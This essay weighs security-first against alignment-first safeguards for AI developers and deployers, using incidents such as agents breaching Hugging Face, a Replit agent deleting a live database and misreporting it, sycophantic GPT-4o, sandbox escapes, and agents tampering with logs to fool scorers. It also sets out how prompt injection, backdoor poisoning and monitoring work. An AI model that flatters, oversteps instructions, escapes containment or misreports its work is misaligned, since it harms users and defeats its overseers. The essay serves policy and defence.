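Vetting users is the right sort of solution, because it supplies the missing information about who is asking. TechRadar describes OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which gives selected security teams fuller use of its models. When reporters asked whether safeguards were getting in the way of security work, Soni and Singh write, OpenAI pointed to a blog post saying that it had brought Hugging Face into the programme. But Hugging Face joined only after the breach. A company that discovers an intruder on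 a Saturday can't wait for an application to go through, and may not want to send logs containing live passwords to anyone else. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model that can run in-house before an emergency, and adds that the episode is no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

David Sacks, formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. He has a point, since refusals achieve little if an attacker can download an equally good model. But Perrigo reports a common view that open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, and defenders can use those months to repair their software. Responding to the wider campaign for open models, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that attackers may have a built-in advantage in some fields, and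 that governments should test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

A measure meant to make one company's model secure left another company less able to defend itself. This complicates the case for putting security first, because anyone who makes it has to specify whose security they mean.

### Harm without an attacker

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people. It praised poor ideas, endorsed users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The following month it said that the new training had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in trials with some users, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly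 off.

Nobody attacked the system, and limiting the model's access to files or websites would have made no difference, because the harm was in the conversation. This case is the clearest support in the table for working on behaviour. It is also a warning for people who favour alignment first, because OpenAI's work on behaviour had made it worse. Users' ratings improved while the quality that OpenAI cared about declined, so more of the same work would not have helped until somebody measured that quality.

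In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

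If the Replit agent had followed instructions, it would have left the database alone. Separating the agent from the database would also have prevented the damage, and Replit could do this without knowing why the agent had disobeyed. Separation would have protected the data even from an intruder who took over the agent, as someone tried to do with Amazon Q that same month. Retraining the agent to respect its owner's wishes would have protected the data much less against a malicious instruction that appeared to come from the owner.

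Anthropic's failures in 2026 resemble the Hugging Face breach on a smaller scale. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration suggests that outside limits failed. The models' behaviour probably failed too, but this is less certain because a model that takes a real company for part of an exercise may be mistaken rather than indifferent to the rules, an explanation that fits OpenAI's agents less well.

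### What incident counts leave out

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases of misconduct by the leading companies' agents, such as escaping from a test, fabricating results or defying the user's wishes. These cases show that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated event. However, their number can't be used to compare accidents with attacks, because METR was looking for agents that misbehaved of their own accord, just as a collection of jailbreaks would include only cases with an attacker.

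Broader collections depend heavily on the news. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, up 56% from about 149 the year before. Part of the rise may come from more people using AI and more journalists writing about it. A chatbot's absurd answer spreads quickly because the user can post it, whereas a company whose model leaked documents to a thief may never find out or may prefer not to disclose it.

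Some trackers, including one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also sort incidents by whether the harm was intentional. The Hugging Face case shows how easily that label can change. On 16 July the company was treating the event as an intrusion by an unknown party and had reported it to law enforcement. Five days later it was treating the same event as an accident at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had not traced the activity, the event might still be recorded as an attack. The classification is still open to argument. Schneier compares the breach with the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges under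 the American law against computer intrusion.

Successful defences distort the figures further. Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 1,000 accidents and attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which defences stop 950. If the public hears about one in five of the accidents and one in five of the successful attacks, a database will contain 200 accidents and 10 attacks. A manager who concluded that accidents matter 20 times as much as attacks might cut the defences, and the next year's database could contain 200 attacks. A manager could make the same mistake with alignment, because nobody files a report when a well-trained agent notices a security flaw and doesn't exploit it.

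Catastrophes are even harder to count, and three years without one is too short a record to reassure either side. If a catastrophe is equally likely each year, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance as high as 63%.

People also disagree about whether the next serious failure will be visible. Kapoor and Narayanan find it reassuring that the recent failures became public while agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing severe harm. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last. The transcripts contain evidence for both views. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. But they were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer,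 and seldom thought about deceiving people. If later agents successfully hide their actions from people, the number of known incidents could fall even as the danger rises.

Individual cases are more useful than totals because they show which remedies were available at the time. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, but nobody could have retrained the agents that day. Two months after release, curing a fault like GPT-4o's flattery might have required new training, but OpenAI could limit the damage at once by restoring the previous version. These cases support having a reliable way to stop or withdraw a system in place before it runs. They don't establish whether next year's money should go to security or alignment, because the record doesn't include the incidents that either has prevented.

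## What each order would require of developers

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant that can read email, search the web and write code. Over about a year, the company will collect data, train a model, test it, let its own staff use it and then release it. It can do some security work and some alignment work at every stage, whichever it puts first. The order matters when both kinds of work need the same people or computers, and when the company has to decide whether a fault is bad enough to stop the release.

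### Security first, from data to release

The company starts by vetting its data. It records the source of every dataset, keeps hashes of what it downloaded, and leaves out sources that strangers can easily edit. Reading samples adds little protection against a careful attacker. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If 100 million documents included that many, reviewers who read 10,000 at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. A complete record of sources is therefore the best evidence at this step, and the company would stop training if a dataset changed without explanation. This work mostly takes staff time, but the company also gives up whatever the model would have learned from the excluded sources.

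The next step is to protect the weights. RAND (2024) points out that they contain the results of all the data, research and computing that went into training, and that a thief can use them cheaply. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than $0.005 for generating 1,000 tokens. At those prices, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million.

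The RAND scale that Ladish used has five levels in full, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders such as dishonest employees |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

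*SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds that attackers at the top level may have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND notes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and that most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. A company can therefore limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 20 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, and somebody may notice in that time. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. For its Astra model, OpenAI strengthened the encryption of the weights and restricted network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

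Training methods are harder to protect than model weights, because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for this know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. A company could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model.

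The company can show that it has reached SL3 by hiring skilled intruders to try to break in, with the time and money of a criminal group. It can't hire a leading state's intelligence service, so for the top levels it has to rely more on the design of its systems as evidence. If it can't show that it has reached the level it chose for this model, it doesn't finish training the model. The cost rises steeply with the level. Ladish's rough guess for SL5 was a third of an AI company's budget.

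The company then trains and tests the model on machines without internet access, after copying over the software packages and web pages it needs. The company has its strongest existing models try to break out of those machines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also recommend attacking every service that a model can access during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. If a model escapes, the company stops the run until engineers have closed the route and checked whether other models used it.

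Before release, outside experts attack the finished system. The company has to state in advance how much money, time, access and knowledge of the defences the attackers will have. Suppose it gives each team $100,000, 12 weeks and a full description of the filters, and promises to delay the release if any team finds a universal jailbreak. If five independent teams all fail, a sixth team of the same kind could still have as much as a 45% chance of success, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 10%, 29 teams would have to fail, at a cost of $2.9 million.

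A sensible company would also run automated attacks, which are much cheaper, and would publish what both kinds of test cost.

Signing the release takes a few hours at most. The company would hold it back if the files differed from those the testers examined, or if someone had stolen the signing key.

A model can pass all these steps and still flatter its users or recommend the wrong drug dose. Under a strict security-first order, the company would find those faults only if it had money left to look for them.

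### Alignment first, from specification to monitoring

If the company put alignment first, it would start by writing down how the assistant should behave, including when an instruction is ambiguous. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this also covered monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts.

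The company can test the specification by giving the same difficult cases to several reviewers. If the reviewers split evenly over whether the specification permits what the Slack agent did, the company should rewrite it before training anything. This step needs little computing power but a lot of senior staff's time.

The company then trains the model on the specification. The model learns whatever the training rewards, so the training tasks need checking too. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI agents and human reviewers to find and fix faulty tasks, and penalising models that exploit their test environments. They also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders. A model that is penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss the cheating. If cheating becomes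 more common during training, the company pauses the run and repairs the tasks.

To test models on realistic use, OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' replies, so the model under test can take a new action without changing real files. This makes it easier to compare models fairly, but the imitated replies may contain inconsistencies that reveal to the model that it is being tested.

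A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, and people usually worry that it will behave worse. In one OpenAI study, however, models that often reasoned about the test itself (which OpenAI calls metagaming) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models. But a company can't assume that the next model will also behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a rate above which a model can't progress further. A company might, for example, delay release if more than 10% of test runs contain signs of recognition.

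Showing that a failure is rare requires many more tests. To show at 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 realistic tasks, the company needs about 300,000 independent runs without one. At 50 cents a run, that costs $150,000. If an automated monitor wrongly flags 1% of the runs and a person spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing them takes 250 hours.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents, AI systems that keep changing a task until another model misbehaves. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. An auditor can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because it deliberately looks for unusual circumstances. The company therefore needs a rule that considers severity as well as frequency. Such a rule might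 stop the release if the assistant deliberately bypassed a security control even once, but allow it despite a hundred clumsy emails.

The company keeps monitoring the model after release, because users will give it tasks that nobody tested. This requires lawful access to a sample of conversations, people to read the ones its monitors flag, and an earlier version of the model ready to restore.

A model could pass all of these tests and still obey a stranger's email, if nobody included a well-written prompt injection among them.

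### Common steps and competing ones

Some of this work serves both orders, so the company would do it in either case.

| Step | Common to both orders? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing training data | Mostly. One team can look for planted text and for tasks that reward cheating | Reviewers' time |
| Writing a specification | Yes. Attack testers also need to know what counts as a failure | Senior staff's time |
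| Restricting access to weights | No, security only | Slower experiments |
| Isolating training and tests | Yes, if the model could attack other systems | Engineers' time and delays to research |
| Attack tests by experts | No, mainly security | Fees, and weeks with the finished model |
| Realistic behaviour tests | No, mainly alignment | Computing power, and weeks with the finished model |
| Monitoring | Yes | Computing power |
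| Signing the release | No, security only | Very little |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model while it generates text or takes actions requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. If nearly all of a training run consisted of such work, a company with 12,000 chips would need about 2,000 for monitoring, leaving 10,000 for the run, and a run that would have taken 10 weeks would take 12. The company would need this monitoring whether it put security or alignment first, because the monitoring is used to look for the effects of intruders as well as the model's own misconduct.

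The two orders conflict most directly in the weeks before release. If attack testers find a jailbreak, the company changes its filters, which may make the assistant refuse more harmless requests, so the company has to repeat the behaviour tests. If those tests lead to more training, the attack results no longer apply to the current model. If attack tests take four weeks and behaviour tests take three, two rounds of both take 14 weeks. A company that has promised to launch in 10 weeks has to decide which results to leave out of date, and that decision is better evidence of its priority than its budget is.

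Both orders could also encourage a developer to rely too much on the final tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise developers and researchers who argue that a system is safe because nobody found a serious fault in it just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. A proper argument for releasing the company's assistant would therefore also explain why the company chose certain data and training methods, and what it changed when problems appeared.

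### OpenAI's order changes with access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. In research, models train and work in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, they become available to other people and organisations. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

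OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that the model is aligned. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls. It now thinks developers should train leading models without live internet access. Its research systems combine sandboxes that restrict what a model can do, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and a barrier that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to escape containment or contact other agents they should not be able to reach.

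One reason to change the order this way is that containment gets in the way of more work as a model becomes more useful. A model in training can often practise on stored web pages and copies of software. Once OpenAI's employees use a model, they may want to give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, and a sandbox that blocked this access would also prevent much of the work.

The arrangement still doesn't put security strictly before alignment. After July, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and in August it held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, so alignment doesn't replace monitoring when a model leaves the sandbox.

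Containment has since failed. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that finds a website's numerical address, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of the order, even if the project has no off switch of its own.

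Deciding to order a shutdown could take an hour, about 100 times as long as the shutdown itself. Under the system OpenAI described in August, the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. If the alert is in the most serious category, staff should then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI also wants a written argument before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation for every leading reinforcement learning run, with the aim of eventually producing a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as nuclear operators do. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training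 team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The run stops automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

These rules make it clear who can stop a run, but they don't by themselves establish how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the same problem. It requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field, and also during development for models with "Critical" ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, complains that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be sufficient for the safeguards against either misuse or misalignment. It adds that nobody can judge a company's security from such general principles. A reviewer with a veto can still approve a weak case if nobody has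 agreed beforehand what would count as a failure.

Outside assessors could help. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will check whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitors would notice if they did. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

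California's attorney general is more critical of OpenAI's practice. In a lawsuit that ITPro also describes, he cites the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, and he accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's written order of safeguards neither proves nor disproves these allegations.

OpenAI worries that such care would put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors don't take it. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have proposed that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set capability limit. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, which is a reason not to rely on alignment alone.

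The proposal needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist accepts that scores would be hard to compare between companies, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

### What Anthropic and Google have promised

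Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2025 version) lists other commitments that such frameworks share, including testing at specified times and halting development if a dangerous ability emerges before the company has suitable protections.

Anthropic has since weakened its promise to halt. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. By December, Anthropic had still delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

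Google DeepMind has come closer to setting a security threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 recommends security levels based on RAND's for many of the dangerous abilities it lists, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities. In dealing with theft, this resembles the security-first order, but it doesn't put all security work ahead of alignment, and recommending a level doesn't prove that a company has reached it.

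### What the rules require

Governments have mostly told developers to address serious risks without telling them which kind of work to do first.

| Rule | Security | Behaviour | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Evaluations, including attack tests, and action to reduce systemic risks | None |
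| EU code of practice | A stated goal that covers criminals, insiders and other expected attackers | Measures against systemic risks, including loss of control | None between the two, but the company must judge the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights | A published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | None |
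| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and outside assessment | Internal controls and outside assessment | None reported |

The EU AI Act places some duties on developers of all general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training material, but the duties in the table apply only to the most capable models. A developer can show that it meets those duties by following the voluntary code of practice. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer has to publish its safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it can choose its own thresholds, so a company with lenient thresholds could still comply. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

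None of these rules requires good average-case behaviour from a general-purpose model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An assistant that gets one ordinary question in 20 wrong would not breach SB 53 for that reason alone, although it might breach consumer or medical law. Where these rules cover behaviour, they mostly address rare and extreme failures, so they fit worst-case alignment research better than the ordinary improvement of a chatbot.

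Much therefore depends on a company's own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company's practices match the European code and California's law. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) adds that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

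The White House accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI said its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. An auditor could examine security, behaviour or both, so the accord's effect on priorities will depend on what each company asks its auditor to examine.

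### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights has to do things differently, because it can't withdraw the model, watch how people use their copies, or keep its filters attached to them. Ladish's group removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models for a few hundred dollars.

Some of the security-first programme then loses its purpose. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access. Under the European code, a developer likewise need only protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. Before that, protection still matters, because a thief could otherwise make the decision to publish for the developer. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable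 models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Other security steps matter more for open models. Thousands of organisations may build on the same weights, so a backdoor can spread much further, and signatures help honest deployers avoid altered copies. Attack tests have to include fine-tuning as well as hostile prompts, since an attacker can change the model itself. They should measure how much it costs to restore a dangerous ability, because making jailbreaks expensive achieves little if an attacker can remove the safeguards for $300. A developer may therefore want to leave certain material out of the training data so that the model never learns it well, though this could also make the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

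Alignment work still benefits everyone who uses the original version of the model as intended. But a deployer can accidentally undo some of that work while fine-tuning, and the developer can't correct this later. Before publishing the model, the developer should at least test how it behaves after the kinds of fine-tuning ordinary deployers are likely to do.

A flaw can do much more damage if the developer can't withdraw the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would do $1 million of damage a month. If the developer can withdraw the model after one month, the expected loss is $20,000. If the model is open and people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the expected loss is $480,000. To reduce that to $20,000, the developer would have to lower the chance of a flaw from 2% to about 0.08%.

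The developer could make up some of that difference by offering the model through its own website for several months, with monitoring and a way to shut it off, before publishing the weights. That would expose many ordinary faults while the developer could still correct them. It would reveal less about people who want to strip out the safeguards, since they can't start work until they have the weights.

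## What each order would require of deployers

A company that buys an AI product usually can't retrain the model or inspect its training data, so it has to reduce risk by changing the system around the model. In a hypothetical example, a 200-person firm that sells and repairs restaurant ovens and dishwashers wants an assistant that reads email, searches the firm's internal files and sends replies. Staff now write 400 replies a day to people outside the firm. If the assistant saves three minutes on each, it frees 20 staff hours a day, or 5,000 hours in a year of 250 working days.

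The firm can choose the supplier and decide which mailboxes and folders the assistant can open, what outside material it reads, and which actions need a person's approval. It can also keep logs, test the assistant before accepting it, and switch it off. An administrator can withdraw access to a folder in a minute, but the firm can change the model's behaviour only indirectly, by changing the instructions and documents the model works from or by choosing another supplier.

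### Security first: limiting what an email can do

Under a security-first plan, the firm assumes that a stranger will eventually send an email with hidden instructions and that the assistant will follow them.

The firm starts with least privilege. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British and other agencies issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its examples of excessive access include an email assistant that can write to any inbox. When an employee asks the assistant a question, it should be able to open only the files that the employee can open. Otherwise a trainee could ask it for the payroll. The software should also check permissions at every request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent keeps using old permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its components, and the attacker reaches customers'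 accounts.

The next step is to separate untrusted mail from the ability to send. A hidden instruction can make the assistant send the firm's files to a stranger only if the assistant reads outsiders' text, can open the files and has a way to get information out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, though the firm loses a different function in each case.

| What the assistant can do | What a hidden instruction could still do | What staff lose |
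|---|---|---|
| Read outside mail, search files and send | Send internal files to a stranger | Nothing |
| Read outside mail and search files, but only write drafts | Put private information in a draft that somebody then sends | Automatic replies |
| Read outside mail and send, without access to files | Leak other emails that the assistant can read | Answers based on the firm's records |
| Search files and send, without reading outside mail | Little, unless the files contain outsiders' text | Help with customers' emails |

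If the firm chooses drafts, it has to apply the rule to outside text wherever it appears, including a customer's email forwarded by a colleague and a brochure saved in the internal files. It should also stop its mail program from loading images automatically. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could make the assistant put private information into an image's web address, and opening the draft would send it to the attacker. The firm can't build most of these controls itself, so it needs a supplier that offers them, ideally in a product that separates instructions from data as CaMeL does.

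A person then reads each draft addressed to an outsider and presses send. At 30 seconds a message, this takes 3 hours 20 minutes a day, a sixth of the time the assistant saves. Half a minute is enough to notice a strange recipient or an unexpected attachment, but seldom enough to check the facts. At two minutes each, approvals would take up two thirds of the time saved. The firm could require approval for only some messages, but the agencies advise that people, not the agent, should decide which ones.

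The firm also wants plug-ins for the calendar, the stock system and parcel tracking. It permits only checked versions of those three. In another of the agencies' invented cases, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted account. The agencies add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend plain descriptions in a standard format for that reason.

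The firm's recovery plan names the people who can switch the assistant off at any hour. The quickest way is to cancel its login, which cuts its access even if the supplier can't be reached. Staff then save the logs, list the messages sent since the trouble began, warn the recipients and restore the last settings they know to be sound. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs. The plan also has to cover the firm's ordinary work, because without the assistant the firm needs another 20 hours of staff time a day.

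### Alignment first: measuring answers on the firm's own work

Under an alignment-first plan, the firm first measures how often the assistant is wrong. The agencies warn that language models make mistakes quite often, and may make up a plausible answer to a question they can't answer correctly. A public benchmark won't measure how often this happens with questions about the firm's own warranties and price lists.

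The firm takes 500 past customer emails, and experienced staff agree on the right answers before the assistant sees them. Suppose the assistant gets 15 seriously wrong, or 3%. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 5%.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how often staff make the same kind of mistake. If staff time costs £25 an hour, the three minutes saved on each reply are worth £1.25. If a serious error costs the firm £50 on average, the assistant is worth using only if its error rate is less than 2.5 percentage points above the staff's. If staff make such errors in 1% of replies, the measured difference is 2 points and the firm gains slightly. But the true difference could be 1 point or 4, so the firm can't tell from the test whether the assistant is worth using.

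Sorting the errors by subject is more useful. Suppose 100 of the 500 emails were about warranties, and the assistant got 12 of those wrong but only 3 of the other 400. The firm can instruct the assistant to pass every warranty question to a person. The error rate on the rest is 0.75%, and the assistant is worth using for them even if the true rate is about 2%.

Other instructions could require the assistant to cite the document behind each answer, to state when it finds none, and never to promise a refund. The agencies recommend explicit lists of forbidden actions, and settings that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. But the model may not follow a written instruction every time.

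The tests should also check what else the assistant changed. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a reported incident in which an AI agent used unintended means to complete a task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The agent would have passed a test that checked only whether it completed the task.

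The firm would train staff to open the documents the assistant cites and to recognise the subjects it handles badly. After launch, someone would review 50 randomly chosen replies each week. If a model change raised the error rate to 10%, the sample would contain about five errors, and the firm would probably notice within a week.

### Two emails, two failures

Suppose a stranger emails to ask for a quotation for six ovens. The email ends with white text, invisible to a person, instructing the assistant to find the list of prices that other restaurants pay and attach it to the reply. Under the security-first plan, the assistant can only draft the reply, and the person approving it sees an unexpected attachment. Under the alignment-first plan, the assistant sends the reply itself. The 500 test emails came from ordinary customers, so the firm never learned how the assistant would respond to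 such a message. The weekly review takes place after the replies are sent and covers 50 of about 1,600, so it has about a 3% chance of including this one.

Suppose a regular customer asks whether the warranty still covers a dishwasher bought three years ago. Under the security-first plan, the assistant finds an old warranty document among the files it is allowed to open and drafts a reply promising free repairs for five years, although the current warranty lasts two. The person approving the draft sees the right recipient, no attachment and a confident answer, and sends it. Under the alignment-first plan, the question goes to a person because the tests showed that the assistant handles warranties badly.

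A reviewer who knew the warranty terms could catch both mistakes in a careful two-minute check before approving a message. The firm could require this check only for messages with attachments, new recipients or difficult subjects. It could also add emails with hidden instructions to its tests, but passing a fixed set would be little evidence that the system could resist a new one written by an attacker.

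### The cost in staff time

With the same invented firm, the first year might cost the following.

| Work | Plan | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions and separating outside mail | Security | 80 |
| Approving 400 replies a day at 30 seconds each | Security | 833 |
| Checking three plug-ins four times a year | Security | 48 |
| Two half-day recovery exercises for five people | Security | 40 |
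| Choosing 500 test emails and agreeing on the answers | Alignment | 42 |
| Marking the test at the start and after four model updates | Alignment | 125 |
| Writing and revising instructions | Alignment | 20 |
| One hour of training for 200 people | Alignment | 200 |
| Reviewing 50 replies a week | Alignment | 125 |
| Answering 80 warranty emails a day without the assistant | Alignment | 1,000 |

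The security plan takes about 1,000 hours and the alignment plan about 1,500, most of which is time the assistant no longer saves. Together they would take about 2,350 hours rather than 2,500, because nobody needs to approve the warranty replies that people write themselves. The firm would still keep over half of the 5,000 hours. The result depends mostly on how many messages need a person. If approvals took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the security plan alone would take about 3,500 hours.

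The hours also don't account for some of the assistant's lost usefulness. Under the security plan, it can't answer customers at night or help with any folder the firm has closed to it. Staff may look for a way round such limits. Sheh and Geappen mention people who use AI to summarise work emails without their organisation's approval or knowledge. An employee who finds the official assistant too restricted might paste a customer's email into a private chatbot account, where none of the firm's controls apply.

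A trial period in which the assistant only drafts replies would serve both plans. Staff have to read every draft before sending it anyway, so they can record errors as they read. At 400 drafts a day, the firm would have 2,000 marked answers after a week, four times as many as in its original test, though approvals would be slower. The firm could then let the assistant send the kinds of reply in which it rarely made mistakes, as long as they don't involve outside text.

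### What official guidance asks

The EU AI Act applies to deployers in the EU, and to those elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the new dates.

| Duties | Apply from | Would they cover the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | Already in force | Yes |
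| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Partly. The supplier has to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI |
| High-risk uses, such as in employment or education | 2 December 2027 | Only if the firm used it for such a purpose, for example to sort job applications |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |

To support its staff's understanding, the firm only has to take measures suited to what they know and how they use the system. It need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding. An hour of training adapted to each job would be a reasonable start.

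Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains these duties. For an ordinary email assistant, the Act doesn't require the firm to measure error rates or defend against prompt injection, although data protection law requires it to keep customers' personal data secure.

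British guidance asks more of the firm but is voluntary. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* covers organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* reports that the government planned to submit it to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for a wider standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the current version of that standard. To comply with it, the firm would have to:

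- give the assistant only the permissions it needs, and assess the risk of each;
- investigate outside suppliers, and justify in writing any poorly documented component;
- test the assistant before use, with the developer's support;
- train staff in AI security, according to their jobs;
- log what the system and its users do;
- write, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery.

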